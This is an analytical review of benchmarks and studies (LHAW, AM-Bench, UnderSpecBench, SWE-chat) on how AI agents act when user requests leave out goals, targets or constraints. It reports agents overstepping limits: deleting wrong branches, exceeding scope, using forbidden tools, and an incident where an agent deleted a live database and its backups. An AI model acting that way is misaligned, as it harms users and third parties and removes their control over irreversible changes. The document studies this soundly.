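A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first picks out the segments of each request, meaning the short pieces of information that someone could remove. It labels each one as part of the goal, the constraints, the input or the context, then gives it two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes if the agent uses a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. Together they give the segment's priority for removal:

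priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

One task asks for a payroll based on the file "april-attendance-data.csv". Using the wrong file would produce the wrong payroll, so the filename's criticality is 1. The agent might find the right file by listing the folder, so the filename's guessability is 0.5 and its priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If a task requires the agent to give a new file the name the user wants, the agent can't find that name in any folder, so its guessability is 0. If the task fails without that name, its priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

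This is a rough version of expected regret, where criticality is the size of the loss and 1 minus guessability is the chance of a wrong guess. But a language model estimates both criticality and guessability on a three-point scale, so the researchers also test what happens when agents attempt the incomplete task.

Before that, the model rewrites the request in one of three ways. It can delete the segment, replace it with vague words, or replace it with a generic phrase. In one task, the agent has to format a spreadsheet:

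| Version | Colour of the header cells | Alignment of the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Original | sky blue, with the colour code #87CEEB | horizontally centred |
| Deleted | not mentioned | "in their cells" |
| Vague | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered" |
| Generic | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned" |

Of the two blurred versions, "a specific shade of blue" suggests that the user has a shade in mind, while "an appropriate color" sounds like permission to choose. Both are still scored against the same answer, #87CEEB.

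### Sorting the variants by trial

Agents then attempt each variant several times, usually three. Every task has checkpoints, such as creating the right file, and the researchers record which of them each attempt passed. They call this record the attempt's terminal state, and use it to sort the variants:

- A variant is outcome-critical if every attempt fails.
- It is divergent if at least one attempt succeeds but the attempts end in different states.
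- It is benign if every attempt succeeds.

Agents may also fail every attempt because the rewriting has produced a different but valid task. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "Find me all users". An agent that lists everyone has completed the new request but fails the original checkpoints. When all attempts fail in the same way, Pu and colleagues therefore have a language model read the incomplete request and the agents' final responses. They discard the variant if every attempt reached the same answer and that answer completes the task as now worded.

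This screen probably lets through some tasks that can be completed as written. With the colour deleted, the spreadsheet request is only to change the background colour, so green and yellow would both satisfy it. If three attempts produced three different colours, their answers would differ, and the variant could stay in the test as outcome-critical.

To compare the three ways of rewriting, the researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash on variants made from TheAgentCompany:

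| Rewriting | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign | New task | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 146 | 54 | 15 | 18 | 29.6% |
| Vague | 173 | 39 | 5 | 12 | 19.2% |
| Generic | 151 | 54 | 10 | 18 | 27.5% |

Vague wording reduced success the most. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a deletion can make them notice that something is missing and ask. This explanation is plausible, but the counts record only whether the attempts succeeded, not what the agents assumed or asked. The finished test can't be used to check it either, because all 285 variants use deletion. Checking it would require comparing how often agents ask when a segment is deleted and when the same segment is made vague.

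### Success with one and two segments removed

The finished test contains 100 variants from MCP-Atlas, 85 from TheAgentCompany and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro. On MCP-Atlas, 38 of the variants lack one segment and 62 lack two. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, first without the asking tool and then with it:

| Model | Complete request | One segment removed | Two segments removed |
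|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 → 73.7 | 38.7 → 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 → 71.1 | 43.5 → 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 → 68.4 | 40.3 → 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 → 76.3 | 35.5 → 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 → 63.2 | 38.7 → 66.1 |

The three scores of 100% follow from how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a task from MCP-Atlas only if Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each solved the complete version at least once in three attempts. This sensibly avoids blaming a missing detail for a failure that would have happened anyway, but it also keeps some tasks that a model solved only by luck. The researchers applied the same rule to SWE-Bench Pro, with Sonnet 4.5 in place of Opus 4.5, yet they report baselines of 88.0% to 96.0% for the three models, presumably from new attempts. Luck in the original attempts could therefore explain a drop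 of several points on MCP-Atlas, but not drops of about 40 to 61 points.

When models couldn't ask questions, removing a second segment lowered every model's score. The size of that effect is uncertain because each MCP-Atlas variant comes from a different task, so the two groups aren't matched. When models had the tool for asking questions, four of the five scored slightly higher with two segments missing than with one. This may be because a larger gap is easier to notice, or because the tasks in that group were easier to complete once the model had an answer.

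The agents' instructions also told them that the task might be missing critical information, that they should use the tool to ask for it, and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. The results therefore show what agents do when warned to expect a gap, and provide little evidence of how often they would ask unprompted.

### What the sorting builds into the results

Nearly all the benefit of asking came from the outcome-critical variants. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 solved 14% of these without the tool and 76% with it. Its solve rate rose from 53% to 63% on divergent variants and fell from 95% to 85% on benign ones, a drop of two tasks out of 20.

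This pattern is partly circular. An outcome-critical variant is by definition one that agents failed, so low scores without the missing detail show only that the failure repeats or carries over to other models. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2's result seems entirely circular. It solved none of the outcome-critical variants and all of the divergent and benign ones, which is exactly what would happen if the variants had been classified using its own attempts.

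Other models solved many of the same outcome-critical variants with no way to ask for the missing detail: Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. A task labelled outcome-critical can therefore still be solvable without the missing information. An agent that repairs software can read the surrounding code, which may show what the request left out.

The definitions don't determine how much the tool helps. With it, GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 71% on the outcome-critical variants of SWE-Bench Pro. Some of that gain could again be luck, since a model that fails three times may succeed on the next three attempts anyway. But GPT-5.2 also stayed at 100% on all the other variants, so its results can't vary much from one set of attempts to the next.

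### What a question is worth

Pu and colleagues also measured how much each question brought in. These are the results for all 100 variants from MCP-Atlas:

| Model | Runs with a question | Solved without the tool | Solved with the tool | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
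| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions to get there. (Another count in the same paper gives somewhat lower shares of runs with a question, from 44% to 93%, with the models in the same order.)

The last column appears to be the points gained divided by the number of questions in all 300 runs. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions, and 32 / 186 = 0.17. On a test with twice as many tasks, a model that behaved the same way would ask twice as many questions for the same gain in points, so its score would halve. The measure can therefore rank models within one test but not compare results across tests. The highest value, Gemini 3 Pro's 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, is also based on little data, since it comes from a gain of 4.8 points, or about four variants,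 and implies only about 20 questions.

Small gains may not come from the answers an agent receives. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash passed 43.5% of checkpoints without the tool for asking questions and 50.5% with it, even though it never asked one. The difference could be due to chance or to the added warning about missing information and exact answers, which may have made the agent more careful.

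A language model also looked for faults in the questions. It marked 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked questions as asking too much, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It found poorly phrased questions in 97% of those GPT-5.2 runs, mostly because the agent had bundled several questions into one. Whether bundling is a fault depends on the user. Someone called out of a meeting would probably prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions.

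### When the user is said to be busy

In another experiment on MCP-Atlas, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 how available the user was. A "supervisor" was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, a "standard" user was doing other work but could reply, and a "busy executive" was not to be disturbed without good reason. Without the tool, Sonnet 4.5 passed 39.3% of the checkpoints.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Checkpoints passed | Gain in points |
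|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 62.6% | 23.3 |
| Supervisor | 266 | 64.9% | 25.6 |
| Standard | 241 | 63.1% | 23.8 |
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% | 16.7 |

Sonnet 4.5 asked the supervisor more than twice as many questions as the executive. The 124 questions to the executive gained it 16.7 points. It asked the supervisor 142 more questions than that and gained another 8.9 points, less than half as much per additional question. This suggests that when the agent had more reason to avoid asking, it mostly kept the useful questions. It also took the task into account, asking the supervisor 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical variants and the executive 0.22 on benign ones.

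However, the descriptions included instructions as well as information about how much a question would burden the user. The supervisor's description ended with an instruction not to guess. The executive's told the agent to make reasonable assumptions about minor details and to interrupt only if going ahead would cause a factual failure. An agent could produce the same results by following these instructions, without considering the user's time. A cleaner test would say only that the user is free or busy and leave the agent to decide how to act.

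The researchers didn't subtract anything from the score for interrupting the executive, so the experiment can't show which policy was best. If each question burdens a user as much as losing 0.05 points would, the supervisor's extra questions are barely worth asking, and at 0.10 points they aren't worth asking. Pu and colleagues leave measuring that burden to future work.

### Unfinished work and broken rules

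In LHAW, a detail is important if agents fail without it. But an agent can also finish the job while doing something the user would have forbidden. AM-Bench, the test of goals, context and constraints from the first section, scores task completion and these violations separately.

Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from two existing tests and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by supplying its input text and carrying out its actions. They tried every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs, each limited to five minutes.

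In one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it is told to produce "a suitable summary" of the file, and in the version with a missing goal, it is given the file's name but not told what to do with it. In every version, the agent succeeds if it produces the line count and obeys the rules of the complete request.

| Version | Completed the task | Kept the rules | Did both | Asked for information | Estimated success with answers |
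|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

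Without a clear goal, agents mostly left the work unfinished and did no harm. Without clear constraints, they finished about as often as usual but broke the rules. They also asked least about constraints, perhaps because an agent that doesn't know about a rule still has a job to do and tools that work, whereas an agent without a goal has no obvious next step.

Agents that left the work unfinished did not always ask for what they needed. When the goal was missing, at least 54% of runs neither completed the task nor asked for anything. The researchers also examined 112 runs with a missing goal in which the model GLM-5.3, using the harness Codex, followed the rules but didn't finish. The agent asked for information in 55 of them and stopped or went astray in the other 57.

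The 0% result for missing constraints is less alarming than it seems. In one task, the agent has to find times for a meeting, and the complete request forbids it to open protected profiles and validation packets. The version with missing constraints drops this ban, removes the warnings from the descriptions of those tools, and adds "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opens the packet is following its instructions. The general guidelines for writing these variants allowed such encouragement, so other tasks may contain it too. The result shows that agents use tools forbidden in the complete request when the incomplete one doesn't forbid them and may even recommend them. These variants don't measure how often agents would do so if the request merely left out the ban.

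The word "constraint" also means different things in the two tests. In LHAW, it includes thresholds, date ranges and methods, which an agent needs to get the right answer. Opus 4.5 solved 36.7% of MCP-Atlas tasks with these constraints removed, and the asking tool raised that by 40.8 percentage points. In AM-Bench, constraints are mostly permissions, which an agent can ignore and still produce a correct result. Daniel's "home all day on Friday 12 June" is the first kind of constraint, and "don't agree to pay for anything" would be the second.

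### Missing against ambiguous information

Success in AM-Bench was lower when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, whether the information concerned goals, context or constraints. This seems to contradict the trials by Pu and colleagues, in which vague wording harmed performance more than deleting information did.

The two comparisons differ in how much information they remove. Replacing #87CEEB with "a specific shade of blue" leaves the agent without the code, just as deleting it does, so both versions have nearly the same gap. In AM-Bench, the missing versions usually have a larger gap than the vague ones. For example, "a suitable summary" still tells the agent to summarise something, but the version with the missing goal doesn't. The results are compatible if a larger gap does more harm, and if vague wording does more harm than leaving the detail out when the gap is the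 same size.

Agents also asked more often about missing goals than about ambiguous ones (31.8% versus 13.2%), and somewhat more often about missing context than about ambiguous context. For constraints, they asked slightly more often about ambiguous ones, where the agent can at least see that a constraint exists.

### Estimating the value of unanswered questions

Agents in AM-Bench received no answers to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how well the agents would have done with answers. Whenever an agent asked for information, the researchers replaced that run's result with the average of the three runs in which the same model and harness had the complete request. If two of those three runs succeeded, the new result was 0.67.

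For missing goals, this raises success from 12.5% to 36.6%, which is above the estimate for ambiguous goals. For missing constraints, it raises success only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents asked questions in so few runs. About 65% of the runs in which they did ask would have succeeded with complete information.

These estimates are probably too high for the runs in which agents asked. They are calculated as if the user replied with everything in the complete request, even when the agent asked about only one detail, and as if the agent had known it all from the start. Laban and colleagues found that models that start badly often fail to recover after they receive the rest of the information. The estimates also don't count any rule that the agent broke before it asked. However, they include no gain for runs in which the agent didn't ask, and agents would probably ask more often if they had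 a tool for asking or were reminded that they may ask.

### How the harness changes the rate

Agents asked for clarification most often in the harness NullClaw, in 26.6% of runs with incomplete requests. The rates in the other three harnesses ranged from 8.5% to 10.7%. The contrast was greatest for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in another harness, OpenClaw. NullClaw accounts for almost all of the variation between harnesses. Without it, the models differ more than the harnesses do.

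Models that asked more questions weren't always more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% of runs in NullClaw and 19.4% in OpenClaw, whereas DeepSeek asked more often in NullClaw. A clarification rate measured in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same model asks in another. Huang and colleagues didn't establish which feature of NullClaw prompts the questions, and the harnesses differ in their instructions, memory and permissions.

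### How often deployed agents ask

Researchers made all these tasks incomplete on purpose. Records of real sessions show how often agents ask for clarification when people use them for their own work.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that it may not be asking at the right moments. Features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent plans before it acts, may also affect how often it asks.

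According to Claude, which sorted the stops by reason, the agent stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13% of cases. It stopped more often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to get test results or other diagnostic information (21%). Other stops were for passwords, access or approval.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In this data, Claude Code stopped to ask in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and after about 46% of prompts they responded with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed.

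In SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification. Anthropic found the opposite for the same product. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising and don't explain it. The developers they studied are early adopters who work on public projects, and the two teams may have counted different things as a request for clarification. Anthropic's data also ends in early 2026, while SWE-chat's runs to September.

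Neither rate shows whether the agent asks too little. Asking in 3% of turns could be exactly right if 3% of turns contained a gap worth asking about, but the agent would be missing most of the gaps if 20% did. To find out, someone would have to judge what each request left out and whether it mattered. The corrections can't replace that judgment, because many concern faulty code that no question would have prevented.

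Users leave many choices to the agent on purpose. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. An agent that asked about every open choice would be of little use to these users, so most gaps in a request can't count as reasons to ask.

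### What wrong guesses cost in practice

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions, including an earlier release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 27% of them the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and 44% of those misreadings began with an instruction that left out something important. One agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages to click through.

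That makes about 12% of all objections. The largest group, 38%, concerned broken constraints that the developer had stated. Most came from a failure to follow a clear instruction. In AM-Bench, agents with the complete request kept the rules in 98.7% of runs, but those runs lasted at most five minutes. In a long session, the agent has to keep obeying a rule that the developer may have stated many messages ago. Writing every rule into the request is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them.

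In 90.5% of cases the developer lost time or trust but nothing in the project broke, and only 11 cases caused damage that was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues caution that limiting the damage depends on developers watching the agent and correcting it. Daniel would notice a mistake only later, because he is at work while his agent writes to Ms Okafor.

These logs contain only the problems that a developer noticed and complained about, so they omit cases where the agent guessed correctly or the developer fixed the code without complaining. The causes are also uncertain, because GPT-5.4 agreed with human experts on the cause in only 72 of 100 sampled cases.

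Real sessions can still supply gaps that people left themselves, which LHAW and AM-Bench lack. A developer's later corrections show what was missing from a first message they had thought was enough. Baumann and colleagues report that two other teams have already turned SWE-chat sessions into tests in which a simulated user, modelled on the real one, responds to the agent as it works.

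## An experiment that varies intent, target and possible damage separately

Daniel's five requests leave out several kinds of detail at once, so a model that starts asking at Level 4 could be reacting to any of them. Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench to separate such causes. It gives coding agents routine jobs from DevOps (releasing software and keeping it running) and varies how clearly the instruction states the action, how clearly it identifies the target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

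An agent can carry out a plausible task on the wrong target. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent that was reportedly working on a test version of the system deleted the live database and its backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on the database.

### One task at several levels

UnderSpecBench has 69 task families, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of work within a code project), silencing an alert or restarting a service. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. The researchers wrote one complete instruction for each family by hand, then swapped parts of it mechanically to make the other variants. Combining four levels of intent, four of target and two of possible damage gives 32 variants per family, or 2,208 prompts in total.

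At the first level of the intent scale, the request states the action in full. Higher levels remove context and add hints that the system is live. At the first level of the target scale, the request names one object, and higher levels use phrases that fit several, such as "the old one". On the damage scale, the same operation takes place either somewhere contained or on a shared or live system, where a mistake affects other people and can't be undone.

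These invented prompts apply the definitions to the task of deleting a branch. Each column changes one scale and keeps the other at its clearest level.

| Level | The intent becomes less clear | The target becomes less clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete the branch alex/login-test from the development project. | Delete the branch alex/login-test from the development project. |
| 2 | We've finished with alex/login-test, so please clear it away. | Delete Alex's test branch from the development project. |
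| 3 | alex/login-test is still there, and customers are using this system. | Delete the old test branch from the development project. |
| 4 | Deal with alex/login-test before the release goes out. | Delete the old one from the development project. |

To raise the possible damage, "the development project" could become "the project every team releases from". The benchmark crosses all three scales, so it also includes combinations such as "Deal with the old one before the release goes out".

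The files, tools and correct action stay the same across all 32 prompts, so an experimenter can compare variants that differ only in the target.

### Scoring by what changed

Each run takes place in a sealed container, and a script restores the original files before the next run. Agents use real versions of light tools such as git, which tracks changes to code, and imitations of services too large to fit in the container. After the run, a program compares the files, command logs and services with their earlier state. For each task, the researchers defined the set of objects the agent should change and the set of everything it must leave alone, and the program checks the changes against both.

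Suppose the project also contains alex/search-test, which Alex still needs, and maria/login-test, which belongs to a colleague. The scoring would work roughly like this:

| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletes only alex/login-test | Safe success |
| Deletes alex/search-test instead | Wrong target |
| Deletes every branch ending in "-test" | Wrong target and excessive scope |
| Deletes alex/login-test with a command that also wipes unrelated files | Excessive scope |
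| Lists the branches and asks which one to delete | No action |

An agent oversteps if it acts on a wrong target, exceeds the scope, or both. Depending on the system, 84% to 95% of runs with a wrong target also exceeded the scope. But only 44% to 74% of runs that exceeded the scope had a wrong target, so agents often exceeded the scope without acting on a wrong target.

This scoring doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. But each task has only one correct action, so an agent that finds another defensible solution can lose credit, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge.

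When the program finds no action, a language model reads the agent's final message and labels it as asking, refusing or deferring. A person who labelled 100 of these messages without seeing the model's labels agreed with it on 85. The person agreed that all 45 messages the model had labelled as questions were questions, but also found six questions that the model had labelled as refusals. The reported clarification rates may therefore be slightly low. They also leave out runs in which the agent acted first and asked afterwards, because those runs count as actions.

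### Acting on an unclear target

Ji and colleagues tested three models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. All three ran in the OpenCode harness. Haiku also ran in Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini also ran in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, making five systems.

The table shows the pooled results at the ends of each scale, averaged over all levels of the other two scales. The last two columns follow from multiplying the first two.

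| Prompts | Runs that acted | Safe successes among those | Safe successes among all runs | Oversteps among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest intent | 72.3% | 50.9% | 37% | 35% |
| Least clear intent | 58.5% | 29.4% | 17% | 41% |
| Clearest target | 70.9% | 67.9% | 48% | 23% |
| Least clear target | 59.5% | 8.6% | 5% | 54% |
| Low possible damage | 65.5% | 42.4% | 28% | 38% |
| High possible damage | 64.0% | 43.0% | 28% | 36% |

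When the target was least clear, agents still acted in 59.5% of runs, and fewer than one in ten of those actions were safe. Compared with the clearest level, the share of actions that were safe fell by 59 percentage points, while the share of runs in which agents acted fell by 11 points. An agent that weighed expected regret would have stopped far more often, because acting was almost always unsafe and it could have asked instead.

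Some of the decline in safe success is unavoidable. If "the old one" fits three branches and only one is correct, an agent that picks at random will be right a third of the time. The decline therefore shows how hard the target was to guess, and the action rate shows how willing agents were to guess it. But 8.6% is lower than a random choice among three or four candidates would produce. Agents may have acted on several candidates at once, which would fit the finding that 87.0% of actions at this level exceeded the scope.

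Agents also overstepped in about a third of their actions when the target was clear. Some of those prompts had an unclear intent, so this rate isn't a baseline for complete instructions. Ji and colleagues average the results for each scale over the other scales and don't separately report the one prompt per task that is clear in every respect, so we can't tell how many of these violations would have happened even with complete instructions.

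The averages also don't show whether agents can cope with a vague intent if the target is unique, as the paper concludes. Checking this would require the intent-scale results for just the prompts with a clear target. The two scales are also hard to compare directly, because one step on the intent scale may remove more or less information than one step on the target scale.

### Differences between the five curves

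The pooled figures give DeepSeek-v4 extra weight. Ji and colleagues mention this without giving its size, but the pooled rates match the separate ones only if DeepSeek supplied about 44% of the runs. These are the separate action rates:

| Level | Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
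| Intent 1 | 58.0% | 60.3% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 87.0% |
| Intent 2 | 60.9% | 57.8% | 68.2% | 49.2% | 82.7% |
| Intent 3 | 30.7% | 34.2% | 54.2% | 46.4% | 81.0% |
| Intent 4 | 41.3% | 42.3% | 44.6% | 35.9% | 81.5% |
| Target 1 | 63.7% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 51.7% | 82.9% |
| Target 2 | 43.8% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 51.9% | 83.8% |
| Target 3 | 44.8% | 40.4% | 56.1% | 45.1% | 84.1% |
| Target 4 | 38.6% | 36.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 81.3% |

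If every system counts equally, the action rate falls from 66% to 49% along the intent scale and from 66% to 50% along the target scale. These drops are somewhat larger than in the pooled figures. DeepSeek's action rate barely changed as the target became vaguer. The other four systems acted less often, but even the most cautious of them acted in more than a third of runs at the vaguest level.

Haiku's curve for intent drops between the second and third levels, by 30 points in OpenCode and 24 in Claude Code, then rises again. Codex-5.1-mini's action rate in Codex falls at every level. Each point is an average over 69 tasks. Curves for single tasks are unreliable because, as Ji and colleagues warn, results for individual combinations are noisy.

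### Possible damage

When a mistake could do lasting harm, the pooled action rate fell by only 1.5 points, from 65.5% to 64.0%. An agent that weighed the consequences would have shown a larger drop. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents respond to what an instruction leaves out, but hardly at all to how much damage the action could do.

The separate results are slightly less discouraging. When the possible damage was high, Haiku acted 3 percentage points less often in both harnesses, and Codex-5.1-mini acted 5 points less often in OpenCode. Haiku in Claude Code also asked more often, in 47.1% of runs compared with 42.0%. Ji and colleagues call this flat, but with 1,104 prompts at each level, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time if the runs were independent. These effects are small, but people in the experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues were also only modestly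 more cautious when mistakes had worse consequences.

Expected regret predicts that possible damage matters only when the agent is unsure what to do. An engineer who knows which branch to delete has no reason to ask just because the project is important. A quarter of the prompts name a unique target, so averaging over all prompts could hide part of the effect, but not most of it. If high stakes lowered the rate of action by 10 points when the target was unclear and had no effect otherwise, the average would fall by 7.5 points.

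The way the experiment conveys danger may matter more. It changes only the wording of the instruction, so an agent that inspects the project finds the same files and services whether or not the prompt calls it a live system. The higher levels of the intent scale also add hints of a live system. A prompt with unclear intent and low possible damage may therefore still sound risky, which would shrink the difference between the two damage levels.

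How far a mistake spreads also depends on the task. In seven of the nine task groups, agents mostly change one contained object, such as a branch or a build file, and they exceeded the scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for tasks that control how software is deployed and how traffic reaches it, and 77.2% for tasks that control infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. For example, changing a shared alert rule can also silence alerts that the user didn't mention.

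These groups contain different tasks, so they aren't matched in the way that makes the three scales informative. A high rate may also mean that the safe solution is harder to carry out, even with a complete instruction. The infrastructure group is small as well. Ji and colleagues say in one place that it has three task families but list seven in another, and the total of 69 is correct only if there are seven.

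### Questions about targets and questions about intent

Asking rose steadily as the target became less clear. Along the intent scale, it peaked at the third level. These are the figures for Haiku in Claude Code, where the last column is what remains after acting and asking:

| Intent level | Acted | Asked | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 33.9% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 63.1% | 2.7% |
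| 4 | 42.3% | 49.6% | 8.1% |

Three quarters of the prompts at the first level have an unclear target, so the 30.2% rate of asking there doesn't mean that Haiku asked needlessly about clear instructions. Between the third level and the fourth, where the intent is vaguest, the share of runs in which Haiku asked fell by 13.5 percentage points. The share in which it guessed and acted rose by 8.1 points, and the share in which it neither acted nor asked rose by 5.4.

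Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily an agent can ask about what is missing. When the target is unclear, the agent can list the possible targets and ask which one the user means. They argue that when the intent is vague, the agent has nothing concrete to ask, and that a warning about possible damage signals danger without identifying a missing fact.

That explanation fits the target scale well, but an agent can nearly always ask a general question. If told to "deal with" a branch, it can ask what the user wants done with it. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents asked most often when the goal was missing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a vague intent leaves nothing to ask. However, their tasks and models were different, and agents may be more likely to ask when given a file with no instructions than when given a vague order.

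An experimenter could test the explanation by changing how easy the question is to form. One prompt might say that the user wants the branch either deleted or archived, without saying which. The intent is then unclear, but the agent has two options to ask about, so it should ask for clarification more often, as it does when the target is unclear. In another version, the target would be unclear but the agent could not list the branches. If seeing the candidates prompts the question, the agent should then ask less often.

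The higher levels of the intent scale both remove context and hint at a live system, so either change, or both, could explain why Haiku began asking much more at the third level. The damage scale gives some evidence that the hints were not the whole cause. It also contrasts contained systems with live ones, but changed Haiku's action rate by only about 3 points, compared with 24 to 30 points between the second and third intent levels. However, the wording of the hints may differ between the scales. A cleaner test would remove context without mentioning a live system, and separately add that mention to an otherwise complete instruction.

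The peak may also be specific to Haiku. Haiku's action rate rose again at the fourth level in both harnesses, whereas Codex-5.1-mini's kept falling in both. If Codex-5.1-mini also asked less at that level, it must have stopped in other ways more often, since it didn't act more.

### The same model in two harnesses

These are the results for all 32 kinds of prompt together, as shares of all runs:

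| System | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked | Refused | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

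With OpenCode as the harness, the clarification rate ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek to 38.3% for Haiku. Changing the harness affected Haiku's rate less but tripled Codex-5.1-mini's, from 10.5% to 31.8%. Ji and colleagues conclude that the tendency to ask is mainly a property of the model and that the harness affects whether the model acts on it. In AM-Bench, by contrast, request rates varied more between harnesses than between models.

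According to Ji and colleagues, Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in Codex but replaced them with trial runs and other forms of deferring in OpenCode. The results only partly support this. In OpenCode, the model asked in 21.3 percentage points fewer runs, while deferring rose by 7.1 points, refusing by 2.3 and acting by 9.4. The drop in asking was therefore offset more by acting than by deferring.

Those additional actions weren't worse overall. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, but it overstepped about equally often in both harnesses. It achieved safe success in 25.3% of runs in OpenCode, compared with 15.5% in Codex. Haiku similarly asked 6 percentage points more often in Claude Code but overstepped only about 1 point less often.

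Ji and colleagues recommend harnesses with a built-in tool for asking the user. They suspect that such a tool is why Codex-5.1-mini asked more in Codex, but they didn't test this, and the harnesses could differ in their instructions and in many other ways. Adding the tool to OpenCode or removing it from Codex, with everything else unchanged, would test the explanation. The tool could be worthwhile even if it didn't reduce overstepping, because a user can answer a question but learns little from a run that stops without asking one.

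DeepSeek's lead in safe success comes almost entirely from acting more often. Among the runs in which each system acted, DeepSeek was safe in 44%, Haiku in 42% in OpenCode and 44% in Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini in 44% in OpenCode and 32% in Codex. Haiku did not act in about half its runs, yet the actions it took were no safer than DeepSeek's. Haiku may be less capable and have avoided even more mistakes by asking, or it may have asked about many cases it would have got right.

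Safe success is also a poor basis for ranking these systems because no user answers their questions, so an agent that correctly asks which branch to delete scores the same as one that gives up. (DeepSeek also ended about 11% of its runs without acting, asking, refusing or deferring, presumably with an empty final message.) Ji and colleagues list credit for questions and safe restraint as a next step.

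### How often agents overstep

Agents violated at least one boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract reports a range of 55.8% to 67.8%, but the introduction says this covers only runs in which the agent acted. The lower range better describes how often a violation followed an instruction, and the higher one how risky an action was once taken.

Both ranges depend on the mix of prompts. Three quarters of the instructions have an unclear target, and half describe high possible damage. A team that names its targets precisely would presumably see fewer violations, so the rates can't predict how often deployed agents overstep.

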